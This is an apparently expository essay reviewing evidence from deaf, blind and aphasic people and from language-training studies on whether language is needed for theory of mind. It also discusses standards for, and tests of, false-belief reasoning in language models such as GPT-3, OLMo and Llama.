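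Because the homesigners were adults, their results could not show how language affects these abilities during childhood. Gagne, Goico and colleagues therefore gave the same kinds of test to 35 deaf people aged 6 to 22 in a large but isolated Peruvian city (*False belief understanding requires language experience, but its precursor abilities do not*, 2018). Their language experience ranged from none to 16 years, averaging about eight. This range let the researchers look for a gradual effect of language instead of comparing a few separate groups.

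All but one of the 35 participants passed the false-photograph task, and the researchers excluded that one for not understanding it. Language experience was also essentially unrelated to scores on the two tests of visual perspective, with correlations of 0.14 and 0.10. This fits the results from the Nicaraguan homesigners.

Only seven of the 35 passed the false-belief test based on misleading appearances, and 11 passed the test based on unexpected contents. Participants who were older and had more language experience were more likely to pass the appearance test, but language experience did not predict success on the contents test. Despite the confident title of their presentation, Gagne and colleagues accept that the link between language and understanding false beliefs was not straightforward in this group.

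The lack of a link between language and the contents test is not strong evidence that language is irrelevant to it. With 11 passes among 35 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. It also measured language crudely, by counting the years since participants said they had first encountered a language. Someone who spent eight years in a class with a fluent signer would get the same number as someone who picked up a few signs from a cousin eight years ago.

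The low overall scores are more worrying. The participants had an average of eight years' experience of language, and even the youngest were old enough to pass an ordinary false-belief test, but four-fifths failed the appearance test. Either their access to language was much poorer than one would expect after eight years, or the test is hard for reasons unrelated to language. More of them passed the contents test than the appearance test, the reverse of what happened in Nicaragua, so it isn't clear which test is easier.

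### What such small samples can show about necessity

All four homesigners failed, but four is a very small sample. If half of all homesigners could pass, four chosen at random would all fail one time in 16. The comparison with the other groups is even weaker evidence. Seven of the 18 participants in the Nicaraguan study passed at least one test, and if those seven had been distributed among the groups at random, none would have been a homesigner about one time in nine. The second test adds little, because everyone who passed the matchbox task had also passed the cookie task.

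The claim that language is necessary for theory of mind allows no exceptions, so a single homesigner who reliably passed would refute it, and no number of failures can fully establish it. The Peruvian group included people with no language experience, and one clear pass among them would matter more than the correlation for the whole group.

The Nicaraguan studies make a stronger case for necessity together than separately. Homesigners failed, people who started late often failed, and first-cohort signers got better at one task as they used more mental-state signs. But the studies are not fully independent. Pyers devised the test with the newcomer and co-wrote the Peruvian study, and the researchers drew repeatedly on the same small community of first-cohort signers.

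The deaf groups also differed in more than language. Deaf Nicaraguans who learned to sign gained a school, teachers and deaf friends at the same time, while homesigners had none of these. The hearing adults are the only group with a language but little schooling, and their results are mixed, so language and schooling may both matter.

The evidence counts heavily against the idea that watching and dealing with other people for long enough reliably produces an understanding of false belief, since the homesigners had done so for about 30 years. The evidence moderately supports the claim that people need language, or something that usually comes with it, to pass explicit false-belief tests. It gives much less support to the stronger claim that nobody could represent a false belief without language, because the people who failed these tests may have understood more than the tests could detect.

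## Language training, blindness and aphasia

The Nicaraguan studies can't show how much language itself helped people, because they gained it along with schooling and deaf friends. Other kinds of evidence separate language more cleanly from what usually comes with it. In a training experiment, researchers give children a few hours of carefully chosen language and change nothing else in their lives. People born blind have language without sight. Adults with aphasia, a loss of language due to brain damage, had a full language for decades before they lost much of it.

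### Training hearing children

In 2003 Hale and Tager-Flusberg trained 60 preschoolers who had failed tests of both false belief and sentential complements. One group practised false-belief stories, and another practised complements by reporting what someone had said. A control group practised relative clauses, which also put one clause inside another but describe a person or thing, as in "the boy who kissed Grover". The first two groups improved on later false-belief tests, but the control group did not. Practice with false belief did not make children better at complements, so children can apparently improve at false belief without improving at this grammar.

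In *The role of language in the development of false belief understanding* (2003), Lohmann and Tomasello gave German-speaking children three training sessions. Some children explored deceptive objects, such as a pen that looks like a flower, while an experimenter talked about what each object seemed to be and what it really was, without using mental-state words. Others heard sentences with complements but saw no deceptive objects. Both groups improved in false belief understanding, and children who got both kinds of training improved most. Children who explored the deceptive objects with hardly any talk did not improve.

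That last group had direct evidence that appearances can mislead, but it did not help them. The homesigners had also just been fooled by the fake cookies, and still did not expect a newcomer to be fooled. People may therefore learn little about false belief from being wrong unless somebody talks about it.

Gola (2012) compared complements about different people. English-speaking children improved if they heard about what "you" or "she" thought, but not if they heard only about what "I" thought. Each group had just 12 children, and the test had just three false-belief questions. Some of the "I" sentences were also very odd, such as "Do I think this is a golf ball?"

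In *Do complement clauses with first- or third-person perspective support false-belief reasoning?*, Boeg Thomsen, Kandemirci and colleagues describe a more serious problem. All three experiments, and two later ones, used complements in the false-belief tests themselves. For example, Hale and Tager-Flusberg asked children, "What did you think was in the box when you first saw it?" Training could have helped children understand this question without teaching them anything about belief, as Westra's account would predict.

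The results of San Juan and Astington (2017) fit this worry. Complement training did not help children answer the spoken false-belief questions, which contained no complements. It did make a difference on the eye-tracking test, where the prompts used complements, as in "I wonder where [she] is going to put it".

The training sentences had problems too. Hale and Tager-Flusberg's complement group heard only two genuine complements, because most of the sentences quoted speech directly, as in "The boy says, 'I kissed Grover.'" Lohmann and Tomasello's talk-only group, which should have heard none, seems to have heard "Let's hear what he says" 16 times.

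Boeg Thomsen and colleagues tried to avoid these problems in their own experiment with 76 English-speaking three-year-olds. All the children did the same activities in five sessions over three weeks. In one activity, a puppet mistook a banana-shaped bar of soap for a banana and then discovered the truth. In another, the puppet saw an ear through a hole in a page and guessed which animal was on the next page. The three groups differed only in the sentences they heard. One group heard simple statements such as "That's a tiger", another heard "I think that that's a tiger", and the third heard "He thinks that that's a tiger". The false-belief tests contained no complements.

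Across all the groups, the average score rose from 1.97 to 2.29 out of 5. The "I think" group progressed more than the group that heard simple statements, after the researchers controlled for vocabulary, memory and several other skills. The "he thinks" group's progress did not differ reliably from that of either group.

Boeg Thomsen and colleagues consider this strong support for the idea that complements help children understand false belief, but the effect looks modest. In their statistical model, the advantage of hearing "I think" was 0.35 points per question for a child who had scored zero on a 32-point test of complements before the training, and it shrank by about 0.03 for each point scored. A child who scored 5 would gain about one extra correct answer in five, but the average child scored about 10, where the advantage nearly disappears. The training therefore seems to have helped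 mainly children who were weak at complements, as the complement account predicts. The researchers also had not registered their analysis in advance.

The experiment can't separate the effects of grammar and vocabulary, because "I think that that's a tiger" adds a mental-state verb as well as a complement. A Mandarin study by Mo and colleagues suggests that mental-state verbs are not essential. Children who practised complements with common verbs of communication did better than a control group, while those who practised with rarer mental-state verbs did not. But that study also used complements in its tests.

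These results are fairly encouraging for learning from text, which contains plenty of complements and talk about how things seem and how they are. It is less clear whether a learner can benefit without taking part. The children in San Juan and Astington's study were the most like readers, because they watched videos instead of playing with an experimenter, and they did not get better at answering questions. Boeg Thomsen and colleagues suggest that passive watching may be the reason, but the children also had only two sessions, which may have been too few.

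### Training deaf children and students

Training has also helped deaf children, who have more to gain from it. Meristo and Surian describe a six-week programme by Wellman and Peterson for 43 deaf children aged 5 to 13 with hearing parents. It used thought bubbles, which Wellman had earlier tried in teaching autistic children. A picture in a bubble shows what a character thinks, so the child can compare it with the real scene.

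| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| False-belief tests (out of 3) | 1.15 | 2.08 |
| Broader theory-of-mind scale (out of 5) | 2.23 | 3.62 |

The control groups improved little or not at all. A gain of almost one point out of three in six weeks is large for children who had been behind for years. It suggests that many of them were already close to understanding false belief, or understood it and needed help to show it. Like a complement, a thought bubble presents something false as one person's view. The result therefore raises the possibility that children need some way of displaying what a person thinks, and that grammar is only the most common one. But the programme also involved a lot of conversation, so it does not show that pictures alone would be enough.

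In two smaller studies, children were trained directly on complements. Tucci and colleagues worked with 13 American children with hearing loss, averaging just over five years old, for 15 to 18 weeks. None passed an unexpected-transfer test beforehand, and 8 of 12 passed afterwards. Some children of this age would have started passing within four months without training. Durrleman and colleagues trained 21 French-speaking children, averaging almost nine years old, on complements of verbs such as "say", and found gains in both complements and theory of mind. According to Boeg Thomsen and colleagues, the false-belief tests in Durrleman's research did not contain complements, so the children had not simply learned the language of the test.

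Even adults may benefit from training. In *Training deaf college students to improve their theory of mind*, Wu, Liu and Zhang randomly assigned 80 deaf students to discuss either characters' mental states or physical events. Meristo and Surian report that the mental-state group had improved after four sessions and was still ahead a month later. Its members also gave more mentalistic descriptions of silent animations of moving shapes, a task they had not practised. In a study of deaf adolescents, training improved ratings of their social and emotional functioning but not their theory-of-mind test scores.

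None of these experiments shows that language is enough for theory of mind. Every child who improved had already spent years looking at people, playing with them and learning some language. Boeg Thomsen and colleagues tried their training on five children who were almost three, and stopped recruiting children that young because they did not seem to benefit. Among the three-year-olds, those with larger vocabularies and better inhibitory control gained more. The training therefore seems to work only on children who already have certain abilities, and we can't tell from it whether a learner without those abilities could get them from language too.

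### Growing up blind

Blind people are the closest human comparison to a learner that can't see. *Neural correlates of theory of mind reasoning in congenitally blind children* (Richardson, Saxe and Bedny, 2023) explains several ways vision could help children understand minds. A child who sees a stain on their own shirt in the mirror learns what it is like to find something out by looking. A child who sees someone frown at an open cupboard can guess that the person expected something else inside. Babies also use eye contact and shared attention to interact with people long before they can talk.

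Visual experience does not appear to be essential for theory of mind. In *Growing up blind does not change the neural bases*, Bedny, Pascual-Leone and Saxe (2009) scanned adults blind from birth as they thought about the mental states of people in stories. The same brain regions responded as in sighted adults, including the right temporoparietal junction, even when the stories were about what someone had learned by seeing.

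The result for seeing is especially relevant to text because adults blind from birth must have learned at least partly from what people say about seeing. They can work out what a sighted person knows from having looked. But they already know from hearing and touch what it is to perceive something, and can treat sight as another way of doing so, whereas a text-only model has no senses to start from.

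Bedny and colleagues conclude that the brain's system for theory of mind depends on innate factors and on experience that the brain represents abstractly, without tying it to one sense. MIT News reported at the time that it was still unknown whether genes or other experience, such as language, organise the regions in this system. In a later review, *Insights into the origins of knowledge from the cognitive neuroscience of blindness* (2012), Bedny and Saxe similarly conclude that blindness changes people's concepts in general very little, even though it reorganises the visual parts of the brain so thoroughly that they help process language.

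Adults' success does not rule out a delay in childhood, and many studies have found that blind children pass false-belief tests late. Ordinary tests are unfair to blind children because they rely on dolls and pictures. Brambring and Asbrock instead used sound and touch to test 45 blind children aged 4 to 10 and 37 sighted children aged 3 to 6. In one test, a child heard the start of a familiar song and said what would come next, but the song had an unexpected ending. The child then had to say what a friend who had not heard this version would expect. Sighted children reliably passed such tests at 5.1 years and blind children at 6.7.

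Something other than lack of sight may cause some of this delay. Begeer and colleagues found a delay only in children whose blindness came from damage to nerve tissue, such as the retina or the optic tract. Children whose blindness came from other problems in the eyeball were not delayed, although they had missed just as much visual experience. Meristo and Surian therefore suggest that differences in how the brain develops might explain part of the delay, and point out that nobody has tested this in deaf children. Such differences would be a poor explanation of the delay in late signers as a whole, however, because native signers are also deaf and generally have no delay.

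Richardson and colleagues found that blind children did only slightly worse than sighted children when asked what characters in short stories thought, wanted and felt. Twelve blind and 21 sighted children, aged 4 to 11, listened to the stories. The blind children answered 70% of the questions correctly and the sighted children 80%. The gap was no longer statistically significant when the researchers added three sighted children slightly outside the age range. The groups did not differ reliably on the false-belief questions alone, or on questions about what a character had seen. With so few blind children, the study could have missed a moderate delay in answering either kind of question.

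In brain scans of 17 blind and 114 sighted children, the regions involved in theory of mind responded in the same general way in both groups, but more weakly in the blind children. Richardson and colleagues conclude that vision makes theory of mind easier to develop but is not necessary for it.

Blind children can't see faces, glances or actions, but they hear conversation, and they catch up on false-belief tests. Late signers can see all of these from birth but miss most of the conversation around them, and some still fail the tests as teenagers or adults. People therefore seem better able to do without visual information about minds than without language. This favours learning about minds from text, because text preserves language.

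But blind children have much more than language. They hear a parent's voice change when something goes wrong. They reach for a toy, find that someone has moved it, and complain to the person who did. When they misunderstand someone, the other person usually notices and tries again. The evidence from blind children therefore shows that children can learn in other ways what they would have learned by sight, but not that they could also replace touch, action and conversation, and no group of people lacks all of these.

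### Losing grammar as an adult

Language could be necessary for acquiring an ability but not for using it afterwards. This is hard to test in late signers and homesigners, because many of them still have limited language when researchers study them. Researchers can separate the two possibilities by studying adults with aphasia who have lost their grammar to brain damage. These adults learned about beliefs with the help of a full language, but now have to reason without much of it.

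In 2000 Varley and Siegal described S.A., a man with severe aphasia. He understood many single words but could not produce sentences, or reliably understand ones whose meaning depends on word order, such as "the dog chased the cat". He still passed false-belief tests in which a container held something unexpected. Varley, Siegal and Want reported a similar patient, M.R., in 2001.

S.A. might have relied on the words he still knew, so tests without words provide stronger evidence. Apperly and colleagues (2006) gave such tests to P.H., a patient who had problems with grammar, including trouble understanding complements. One was a video version of Call and Tomasello's game with swapped boxes. P.H. saw a woman point to the wrong box and had to work out from her mistake where the object really was. He passed this test and even a silent test of second-order false belief. Such tests can detect a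 real loss, since three patients with damage near the left temporoparietal junction failed a similar one in a 2004 study by Samson, Apperly and colleagues.

These are only a few patients, but one person who reliably passes false-belief tests without grammar is enough to refute the claim that adults need grammar to reason about false beliefs.

Shain and colleagues scanned the brains of 151 healthy adults for *No evidence of theory of mind reasoning in the human language network* (2023), and their results support the same conclusion. The brain's language regions responded more to stories about false beliefs than to stories about things like outdated photographs. But this was mostly because the two sets of stories differed in their language, and the regions showed no such difference when people watched a silent film. Understanding a sentence about a belief and working out what someone believes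 therefore seem to be largely separate processes in the adult brain.

This is a problem for one of the arguments most favourable to learning from text. De Villiers considers the possibility that understanding points of view is only a matter of mastering linguistic forms. If so, people who lose those forms should also lose the understanding, but P.H. did not. One could reply that aphasia only blocks access to the grammar, which the patient still has and uses for reasoning. That reply is hard to disprove, but it implies that this "grammar" has little to do with speaking or understanding language.

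The cases are compatible with the more modest claim that complements help children acquire the concept of belief, because P.H. and S.A. had both used complements for most of their lives before losing them.

### Acquiring an ability and using it

| Group | Language in early childhood | Language when tested | False-belief results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late signers | Little | Often fluent | Often delayed |
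| Homesigners | No established language | No established language | All four failed |
| Children adopted from abroad | A first language, since mostly forgotten | Less English than others their age | On low-verbal tests, better than younger children with equal English |
| Adults with aphasia | Full | Little grammar | S.A., M.R. and P.H. passed |

On the whole, early language predicts these results better than current language does. So people may need language mainly to acquire an understanding of false belief, and much less to use it. The experiment in which adults repeated speech suggests that language may still help with use.

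People can also keep other abilities after losing the language they used to learn them. In 2005 Varley and colleagues tested three men with severe aphasia, including S.A., and found that they could still do arithmetic. The men could tell apart subtractions that differed only in the order of the numbers, but not sentences that differed only in the order of the words. People learn arithmetic largely through instruction, yet these men no longer needed sentences to do it.

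What a model learns from text therefore need not be "only words". People can use language to build an ability that later works without it, and a model might also build something from text that is not specific to any wording. A base model's internal operations act on numbers rather than sentences, and training can shape them in any way that improves its predictions.

The brain's language regions do not reason about beliefs, but this also does not show that a system that learns only from language can't do so. A writer uses more than those regions to decide what a character with a false belief will do next. A model is trained to predict the resulting words, so training rewards anything that helps it anticipate the writer's reasoning, as well as good grammar.

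However, aphasia also shows how much human theory of mind may depend on things other than language. When P.H. watched the woman point to the wrong box, he could draw on decades of searching for things and watching others do so. A model has no such experience, because it learned all its operations from text. If language helps children mainly by organising what they have already learned from watching and dealing with people, a model gets that help without the experience to be organised. Text would have to supply the experience too, through descriptions of people looking, forgetting and being surprised. Blind adults show that descriptions can supply some of it, at least for a learner who already has other senses.

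## What would count as a model having theory of mind

A model could pass the Sally-Anne test by building a general understanding of belief from text, or by learning only which answers usually follow stories like Sally's. A good score therefore does not settle whether its theory of mind is genuine. The definition of theory of mind does not settle this either, because it covers what someone can do but not how they do it.

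Researchers and philosophers have proposed at least four standards for theory of mind in a model. They disagree about whether a model only has to behave as if it understood beliefs, or whether it must also have the right internal states, use the same method as people, or be able to apply what it understands when dealing with others.

### Behaviour that beliefs predict

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) defends a standard based on behaviour. He describes three ways to predict what something will do. We can apply the laws of physics to it, or assume that it will work as designed, as we do when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the set time. The third way, the intentional stance, is to treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and expect it to act accordingly. Dennett thinks anything whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" in this way really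 has beliefs.

Philosophers call this view interpretationism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) illustrates its appeal with an imaginary alien, Rudolfo, who settles in the United States and becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. It seems natural to say that Rudolfo believes a field goal is worth three points, even if we don't know what is inside his head.

Dennett's standard is for having beliefs, but it is easy to adapt to understanding other people's. A model would have theory of mind if we could best predict its answers by supposing that it works out what Sally believes. This would have to hold across many kinds of story, including ones in which Sally peeks through the keyhole or gets a phone call from Anne.

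The main difficulty is that the standard may be too generous. Someone could "predict" that a lectern will stay where it is by supposing that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to remain there. Dennett excludes the lectern because we learn nothing new by attributing beliefs to it. But he is willing to grant a thermostat a few very simple beliefs, and accepts that a good enough chess program would have beliefs too.

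He replies that versatile behaviour limits what can be going on inside a system. A simple thermostat could equally control the water level in a tank, so its states are barely about heat. If the thermostat could also see people shivering, work out that Winnipeg is cold in December and shop around for fuel, it would be hard to imagine it doing any other job. The argument is weaker for a text-only model, which has no such connections to the world. It is also unclear how varied a model's successes would have to be for the argument to apply.

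*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a model may be useful to describe in terms of beliefs without this being evidence that it has any. It treats the intentional stance as a practical strategy that implies nothing about what a thing is really like. Dennett claims in his essay that if the strategy works well enough on something, there is nothing more to its having beliefs. But he would agree that our temptation to describe a model this way doesn't show that it has beliefs, because his test is whether the predictions come true.

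### Internal states that cause the answers

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers of mind think that believing something usually involves having a representation of it in the mind, which plays a part in reasoning and action. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) collect five conditions for representation from existing theories. A system's internal states should carry information about the world, cause its behaviour and take part in recognisable reasoning. These states should also mirror the structure of what they represent and result from a selection process, such as evolution or training. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet all five conditions.

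One of their examples is Othello-GPT, a model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, with no description of the board or rules. The researchers then trained a separate program, called a probe, to guess from the model's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time.

This result alone did not show that the model kept track of the board, because the probe might have recovered the list of moves from the model's activity and computed the board from that list. The researchers therefore edited the activity to correspond to a different position, and the model's predicted moves changed accordingly.

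A test of theory of mind could follow the same two steps. A probe might find activity that differs between stories in which Sally thinks the marble is in the basket and stories in which she thinks it is in the box. But carrying information is a weak condition. On the philosopher Fred Dretske's definition, a state *s* carries the information that *p* if, given certain background conditions,

P(p | s) = 1

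and other philosophers require only that *s* make *p* more probable. The words of the story meet this condition too, since anyone who reads them can work out what Sally thinks. To show that the model uses the information, researchers would have to change the activity and see whether the answer switches from "basket" to "box".

Even then, it can be hard to tell whether the activity represents Sally's belief or only where the marble was when she left. In the usual story, she believes the marble is still there, but she wouldn't if Anne phoned to tell her about the move. Researchers therefore need varied stories for this standard too.

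Goldstein and Levinstein are mainly interested in whether a model has beliefs and desires of its own, and they find the evidence inconclusive. They think the most serious problem is that small changes in a prompt can greatly change a model's behavior, which makes it hard to attribute stable goals to it. A model might be able to represent Sally's belief without having any goals. But if it did so only when the story was worded in a certain way, it would hardly have a general concept of belief.

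### The method that people use

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, think much of the disagreement about whether models have theory of mind comes from two meanings of the term. Some researchers credit a model with theory of mind if, given an action, it infers the same mental state that people would. Others also require the model to make that inference using the same computation as people.

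Hu and colleagues prefer to compare computations. They point out that most claims that models have theory of mind rely on models giving the same answers as people, while most claims that they lack it rely on altered tests meant to show that the model uses a different method. Both sides could therefore be right.

To show why matching answers may not be enough, they imagine a robot programmed to touch its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass the mirror test, which researchers use to check whether animals recognise their own reflection, but it would not recognise itself. They also imagine a program that multiplies by looking up answers in a stored table. If someone adds the right answer each time the program fails, its score will keep rising even though its method stays the same.

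The difficulty with this standard is that psychologists don't agree on what people's method is. One proposal is that people have a theory of how beliefs and desires lead to actions, and run it backwards when they see someone act. In mathematical form, for a person whose desires we know, this is

P(belief | action) ∝ P(action | belief) × P(belief)

If Sally wants her marble and walks to the basket, an observer can infer that she probably thinks it is there, because she would be unlikely to go there if she thought it was in the box. Some psychologists think people make such inferences using a theory of how minds work. Others think people imagine what they would do in Sally's place, or go straight from visible cues to a mental state without using a theory. Until psychologists settle this, nobody can say exactly what a model's computation should match.

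The standard may also be too strict. A pocket calculator multiplies, even though it doesn't do it the way a child does on paper. A model that used an unfamiliar method and got every new story right might also have a theory of mind, though one different from ours. The lookup table is a good argument against methods that fail on new cases, but a weaker one against methods that merely differ from ours.

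### Using predictions in dealing with others

In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) distinguish literal theory of mind, which is predicting what others will do, from functional theory of mind, which is adapting one's own behaviour to them. They argue that we can't assume a model will act on its predictions about others, as we usually assume people will.

They measure literal theory of mind by how often a model's predictions are wrong, and functional theory of mind by its regret:

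regret = Σ (r*_t − r_t)

Here r_t is the number of points the model wins in round *t*, and r*_t is the number it would have won with the best strategy against that partner.

In one experiment, models played 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against a partner who made the same move every time. A win earned one point and a loss lost one, so a player who chose at random would have an average regret of one point per round. Mixtral 8x7B Instruct correctly predicted 96.7% of its partner's moves, but its regret was 0.54 points per round. If it had acted on its predictions, its regret would have been 0.05.

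A small model derived from DeepSeek-R1 and trained to reason step by step had the opposite result. Its regret was only 0.07, but it predicted just 64% of the moves. Both models are old, so their scores are weak evidence about current models, but they show that a model can be good at either skill without being good at the other.

However, doing well at this game doesn't require understanding minds. A simple program that learned from the results of earlier rounds had a regret of just 0.08. Riemer and colleagues define functional theory of mind by what a system can do, so they accept that it need not involve an explicit model of what the partner is thinking.

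A better test would involve a partner who doesn't know something. *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task* (Bloom and German, 2000) describes an experiment of this kind with two-year-olds. Each child saw an attractive toy placed on a high shelf while a parent was either present or away. When the children asked the parent for help, they were more likely to name the toy and gesture towards the shelf if the parent had been away. Researchers could similarly test whether a model explains more to a user who has missed part of a conversation.

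### What a false-belief test measures

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is supposed to measure. The same test can be valid for people but not for models. A four-year-old who passes the Sally-Anne test has probably not read hundreds of versions of the story, but a model may have. A model can also get a new story right without reasoning about beliefs. In an example from Hu and colleagues, Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom. A model could predict that Anne will look in the kitchen just from knowing that forks are usually kept there.

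Models can also fail for reasons that have little to do with beliefs. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) cites evidence that many errors on altered tests came from failing to infer what a person can see through a transparent bag. Putting a test into writing can also cause problems. A child watching a puppet show doesn't think about whether the puppet can taste what is in a bag, but a reader who is told that it can't may wonder why the writer mentioned it.

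Bloom and German objected to using the false-belief task as a test of theory of mind long before anyone gave it to language models. They argued first that passing it takes more than theory of mind. A child has to follow what two characters do, remember where the marble was and where it is now, and understand that the question is where Sally *will* look, not where she should look.

Three-year-olds even fail similar tasks that do not involve beliefs. In the screens task, an experimenter puts a marble in a box next to a basket and hides both containers behind a screen. In front of the screen, the experimenter puts another marble in a matching box and then moves it to a matching basket. Three-year-olds have trouble saying where the marble behind the screen is. Older autistic children pass this task and the false-photograph task but fail the false-belief task, so their difficulty seems to be specific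 to beliefs. The homesigners' results suggest that their difficulty is also specific to beliefs.

Bloom and German's second reason is that theory of mind involves more than passing the false-belief task. Children too young to pass it can already pretend, recognise other people's goals and follow a speaker's gaze to learn what a new word means. Three-year-olds and older autistic children both fail the task, yet the three-year-olds are far better at communicating and understanding pretence.

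Both reasons apply to models. A model may fail a false-belief test because of some other part of the story, though probably not the part that is hard for a child. The second reason matters more for models that pass. Children can usually do many other things that involve understanding minds by the time they pass the test, but a model might pass without being able to do any of them.

However, Bloom and German also say that passing the task is informative even though failing it may not be. This does not carry over to models. Bloom and German had in mind a two-year-old or a chimpanzee, which, unlike a model, could not have learned the answer by reading.

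Passing a false-belief test may not be conclusive evidence of theory of mind, even in children. Four- and five-year-olds often give wrong answers when a character's belief is *true*. Some psychologists think these children follow a simple rule, that people who can't see where something is will look in the wrong place. The rule gives the right answer about Sally without considering what she believes. Rakoczy and Oktay-Gür (2020), in *Why Do Young Children Look so Smart*, investigate whether the errors instead come from how children interpret the task. A model could learn this simple rule from stories, so tests of models need true-belief stories as well.

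### What each kind of evidence can address

A person or model can meet some of the four standards and fail others. Homesigners deal skilfully with other people every day but fail false-belief tests. A model might answer every question about Sally correctly and still not detect when its user is mistaken.

| Kind of evidence | What researchers do | Standard it can address | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
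| Exposure tests | Check whether a model trained only on text favours different words depending on what a character knows | Predictable behaviour, in a narrow range of stories | How the model does it |
| Benchmarks | Score answers to many questions about mental states | Predictable behaviour, in a wider range of stories | Whether the model learned the answers or a shortcut |
| Altered tests | Change a familiar story so that the usual answer is wrong | Predictable behaviour, with hints about the method | Whether errors come from beliefs or from something else in the story |
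| Studies of internal activity | Find activity related to beliefs and change it | Internal states that cause the answers, and possibly the human method | Whether the model uses these states outside the test stories |
| Interactive tests | Have the model deal with a partner | Use in interaction | Whether the model represents the partner's beliefs at all |

Exposure tests cover a narrow range of behaviour, but they are the best evidence about where an ability came from because they use models trained only on text.

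A reasonable standard for showing that text can teach theory of mind would be that a model answers correctly across varied new stories because its internal states track the characters' beliefs. Requiring the model to use the same method as humans would be premature while psychologists disagree about what that method is. How well a model uses theory of mind in interaction matters a great deal if it works with people, but is a poor test of what a base model has learned, because a base model is trained to predict text, not to win games or help anyone. In Riemer and colleagues' experiment, base versions of the Llama 2 models predicted their partner's moves more accurately than versions with further training in conversation, but played slightly worse.

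## How much belief reasoning the statistics of text can teach

If exposure to language helps people understand belief, a program that learns only from text should gain some of that understanding too. Trott and colleagues tested this in a 2022 study with GPT-3, then one of the most capable language models. They gave the same short stories to the model and to several hundred people, then checked whether the model's predictions changed with what a character knew and whether those predictions could account for people's answers.

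### Twelve stories in 16 versions

The researchers wrote 12 new stories, so that they could not have been in GPT-3's training text. In one, Anna moves Sean's book from a box to a basket. Sean either watches, and so has a true belief about where the book is, or is out of the room, and so has a false one. The reader has to complete the last sentence, which is either "Sean thinks the book is in the" or "Sean goes to get the book from the". The researchers also varied which place is mentioned first and which is mentioned last. Each of these four features has two options, which makes 16 versions of each story and 192 passages in total.

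Every passage mentions both places twice. A model that always names the last place mentioned, or always names the book's real location, gets half of the passages right. So does a model that has learned that characters in such stories look in the old place, because that answer is wrong whenever Sean saw the book move.

The study recruited 1,156 people online. Each read one passage, typed the missing word, and answered two control questions about where the object was at the beginning and at the end. The analysis included only 613 of them, mainly because 513 got at least one control question wrong.

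### What log odds measure

GPT-3 did not have to type anything. Trott and colleagues compared the probabilities that it gave to the two places as the next word:

log odds = log p(start) − log p(end)

Here "start" is where the character left the object and "end" is where it is now. The log odds are positive when the model gives the start location a higher probability than the end location, and negative when it gives it a lower one. The logarithms are to base 2, so each additional unit doubles the odds. The invented numbers below show how two models might respond to the story about Sean.

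| Model | What Sean saw | p("box") | p("basket") | Log odds | Favours the right place? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing | 0.40 | 0.10 | +2 | Yes |
| A | Anna moving the book | 0.10 | 0.20 | −1 | Yes |
| B | Nothing | 0.10 | 0.20 | −1 | No |
| B | Anna moving the book | 0.05 | 0.40 | −3 | Yes |

Model B gives the basket the higher probability both times, but by a smaller margin when Sean was away. Its log odds depend on what Sean saw, so researchers would call it sensitive to his knowledge even though it is right only half the time.

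GPT-3 was sensitive in this way and favoured the right place in 74.5% of the passages, compared with 82.7% for the people.

The gap between people and GPT-3 partly depends on whom the researchers counted. People's accuracy was 73.1%, slightly below GPT-3's, when the count included everyone who named one of the two places, even those who failed the control questions. Trott and colleagues planned the exclusions in advance, and three-quarters of the wrong answers to the control questions named neither place, which suggests that those people were not paying attention. Studies of deaf children often exclude participants for the same reason. But GPT-3 also failed at least one control question on 14% of the items, and its score apparently includes those items.

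### Whether the model's predictions explain people's answers

Even if GPT-3 had scored as well as people, it might have got different passages right, so the researchers used a stricter test. Suppose GPT-3 gives the same log odds for two passages, one in which Sean saw the move and one in which he missed it. If people answer the two differently, their answers depend on something the model's predictions do not capture.

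In simplified form, the statistical test uses this equation:

log [P(person answers start) / P(person answers end)] = *a* + *b* × (model's log odds) + *c* × F + other features of the passage

F is 1 if the character has a false belief and 0 if the belief is true. Including F greatly improved the prediction of people's answers, so the model's predictions did not fully explain how the character's knowledge affected those answers. If they had, F's coefficient, *c*, would have been about zero, and leaving F out would have made no difference.

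Trott and colleagues conclude that people use something besides language statistics, at least as far as GPT-3 reflects those statistics. That qualification matters because a model's log odds are a noisy guide to what text can teach. They also vary for reasons unrelated to belief, such as how common the word "fridge" is. A better model trained on the same text might leave less for F to explain.

### The same test on 41 models

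OpenAI later withdrew the version of GPT-3 that the researchers used. In their 2026 replication, Trott and colleagues tested 41 open models from five families, including Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, on the same passages and compared the results with the original human answers.

Fourteen of the 41 models, about a third, were sensitive to what the character knew, all in the right direction. The test may have missed a weaker sensitivity in some of the other 27, because it had only 12 stories and the researchers set a stricter threshold to allow for running it 41 times.

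Average accuracy was only 56.4%. Versions of OLMo 2 13B, an open model with 13 billion parameters, had the best score, 74.5%, which matched GPT-3's. OLMo's base version was among the best performers, whereas GPT-3's base version had scored far below its instruction-trained version. The OLMo result is therefore better evidence than GPT-3's that a model can reach this level by predicting text.

Accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. Once the researchers controlled for size, neither the amount of training text nor instruction training had a clear effect. If the trend with size continued, a model ten times as large as the best one would match people. But the researchers also tested seven other models, most with at least 70 billion parameters. All seven were sensitive to the character's knowledge, but they scored between 57.8% and 73.4%, and none beat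 the much smaller OLMo model.

None of the models fully accounted for the effect seen in people. The model whose log odds best matched people's answers explained 26% of the variation between passages. Jones, Trott and Bergen (2024) used a similar approach with five models and six kinds of task, including inferring emotions and working out what a speaker means. Their results were mixed, with models matching people on several tasks.

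### The influence of "thinks"

GPT-3 favoured the start location more often when the last sentence was about where Sean "thinks" the book is than when it was about where he "goes to get" it. The 2026 study found the same bias in most of the newer models. The researchers then went back to the human answers and found it there too.

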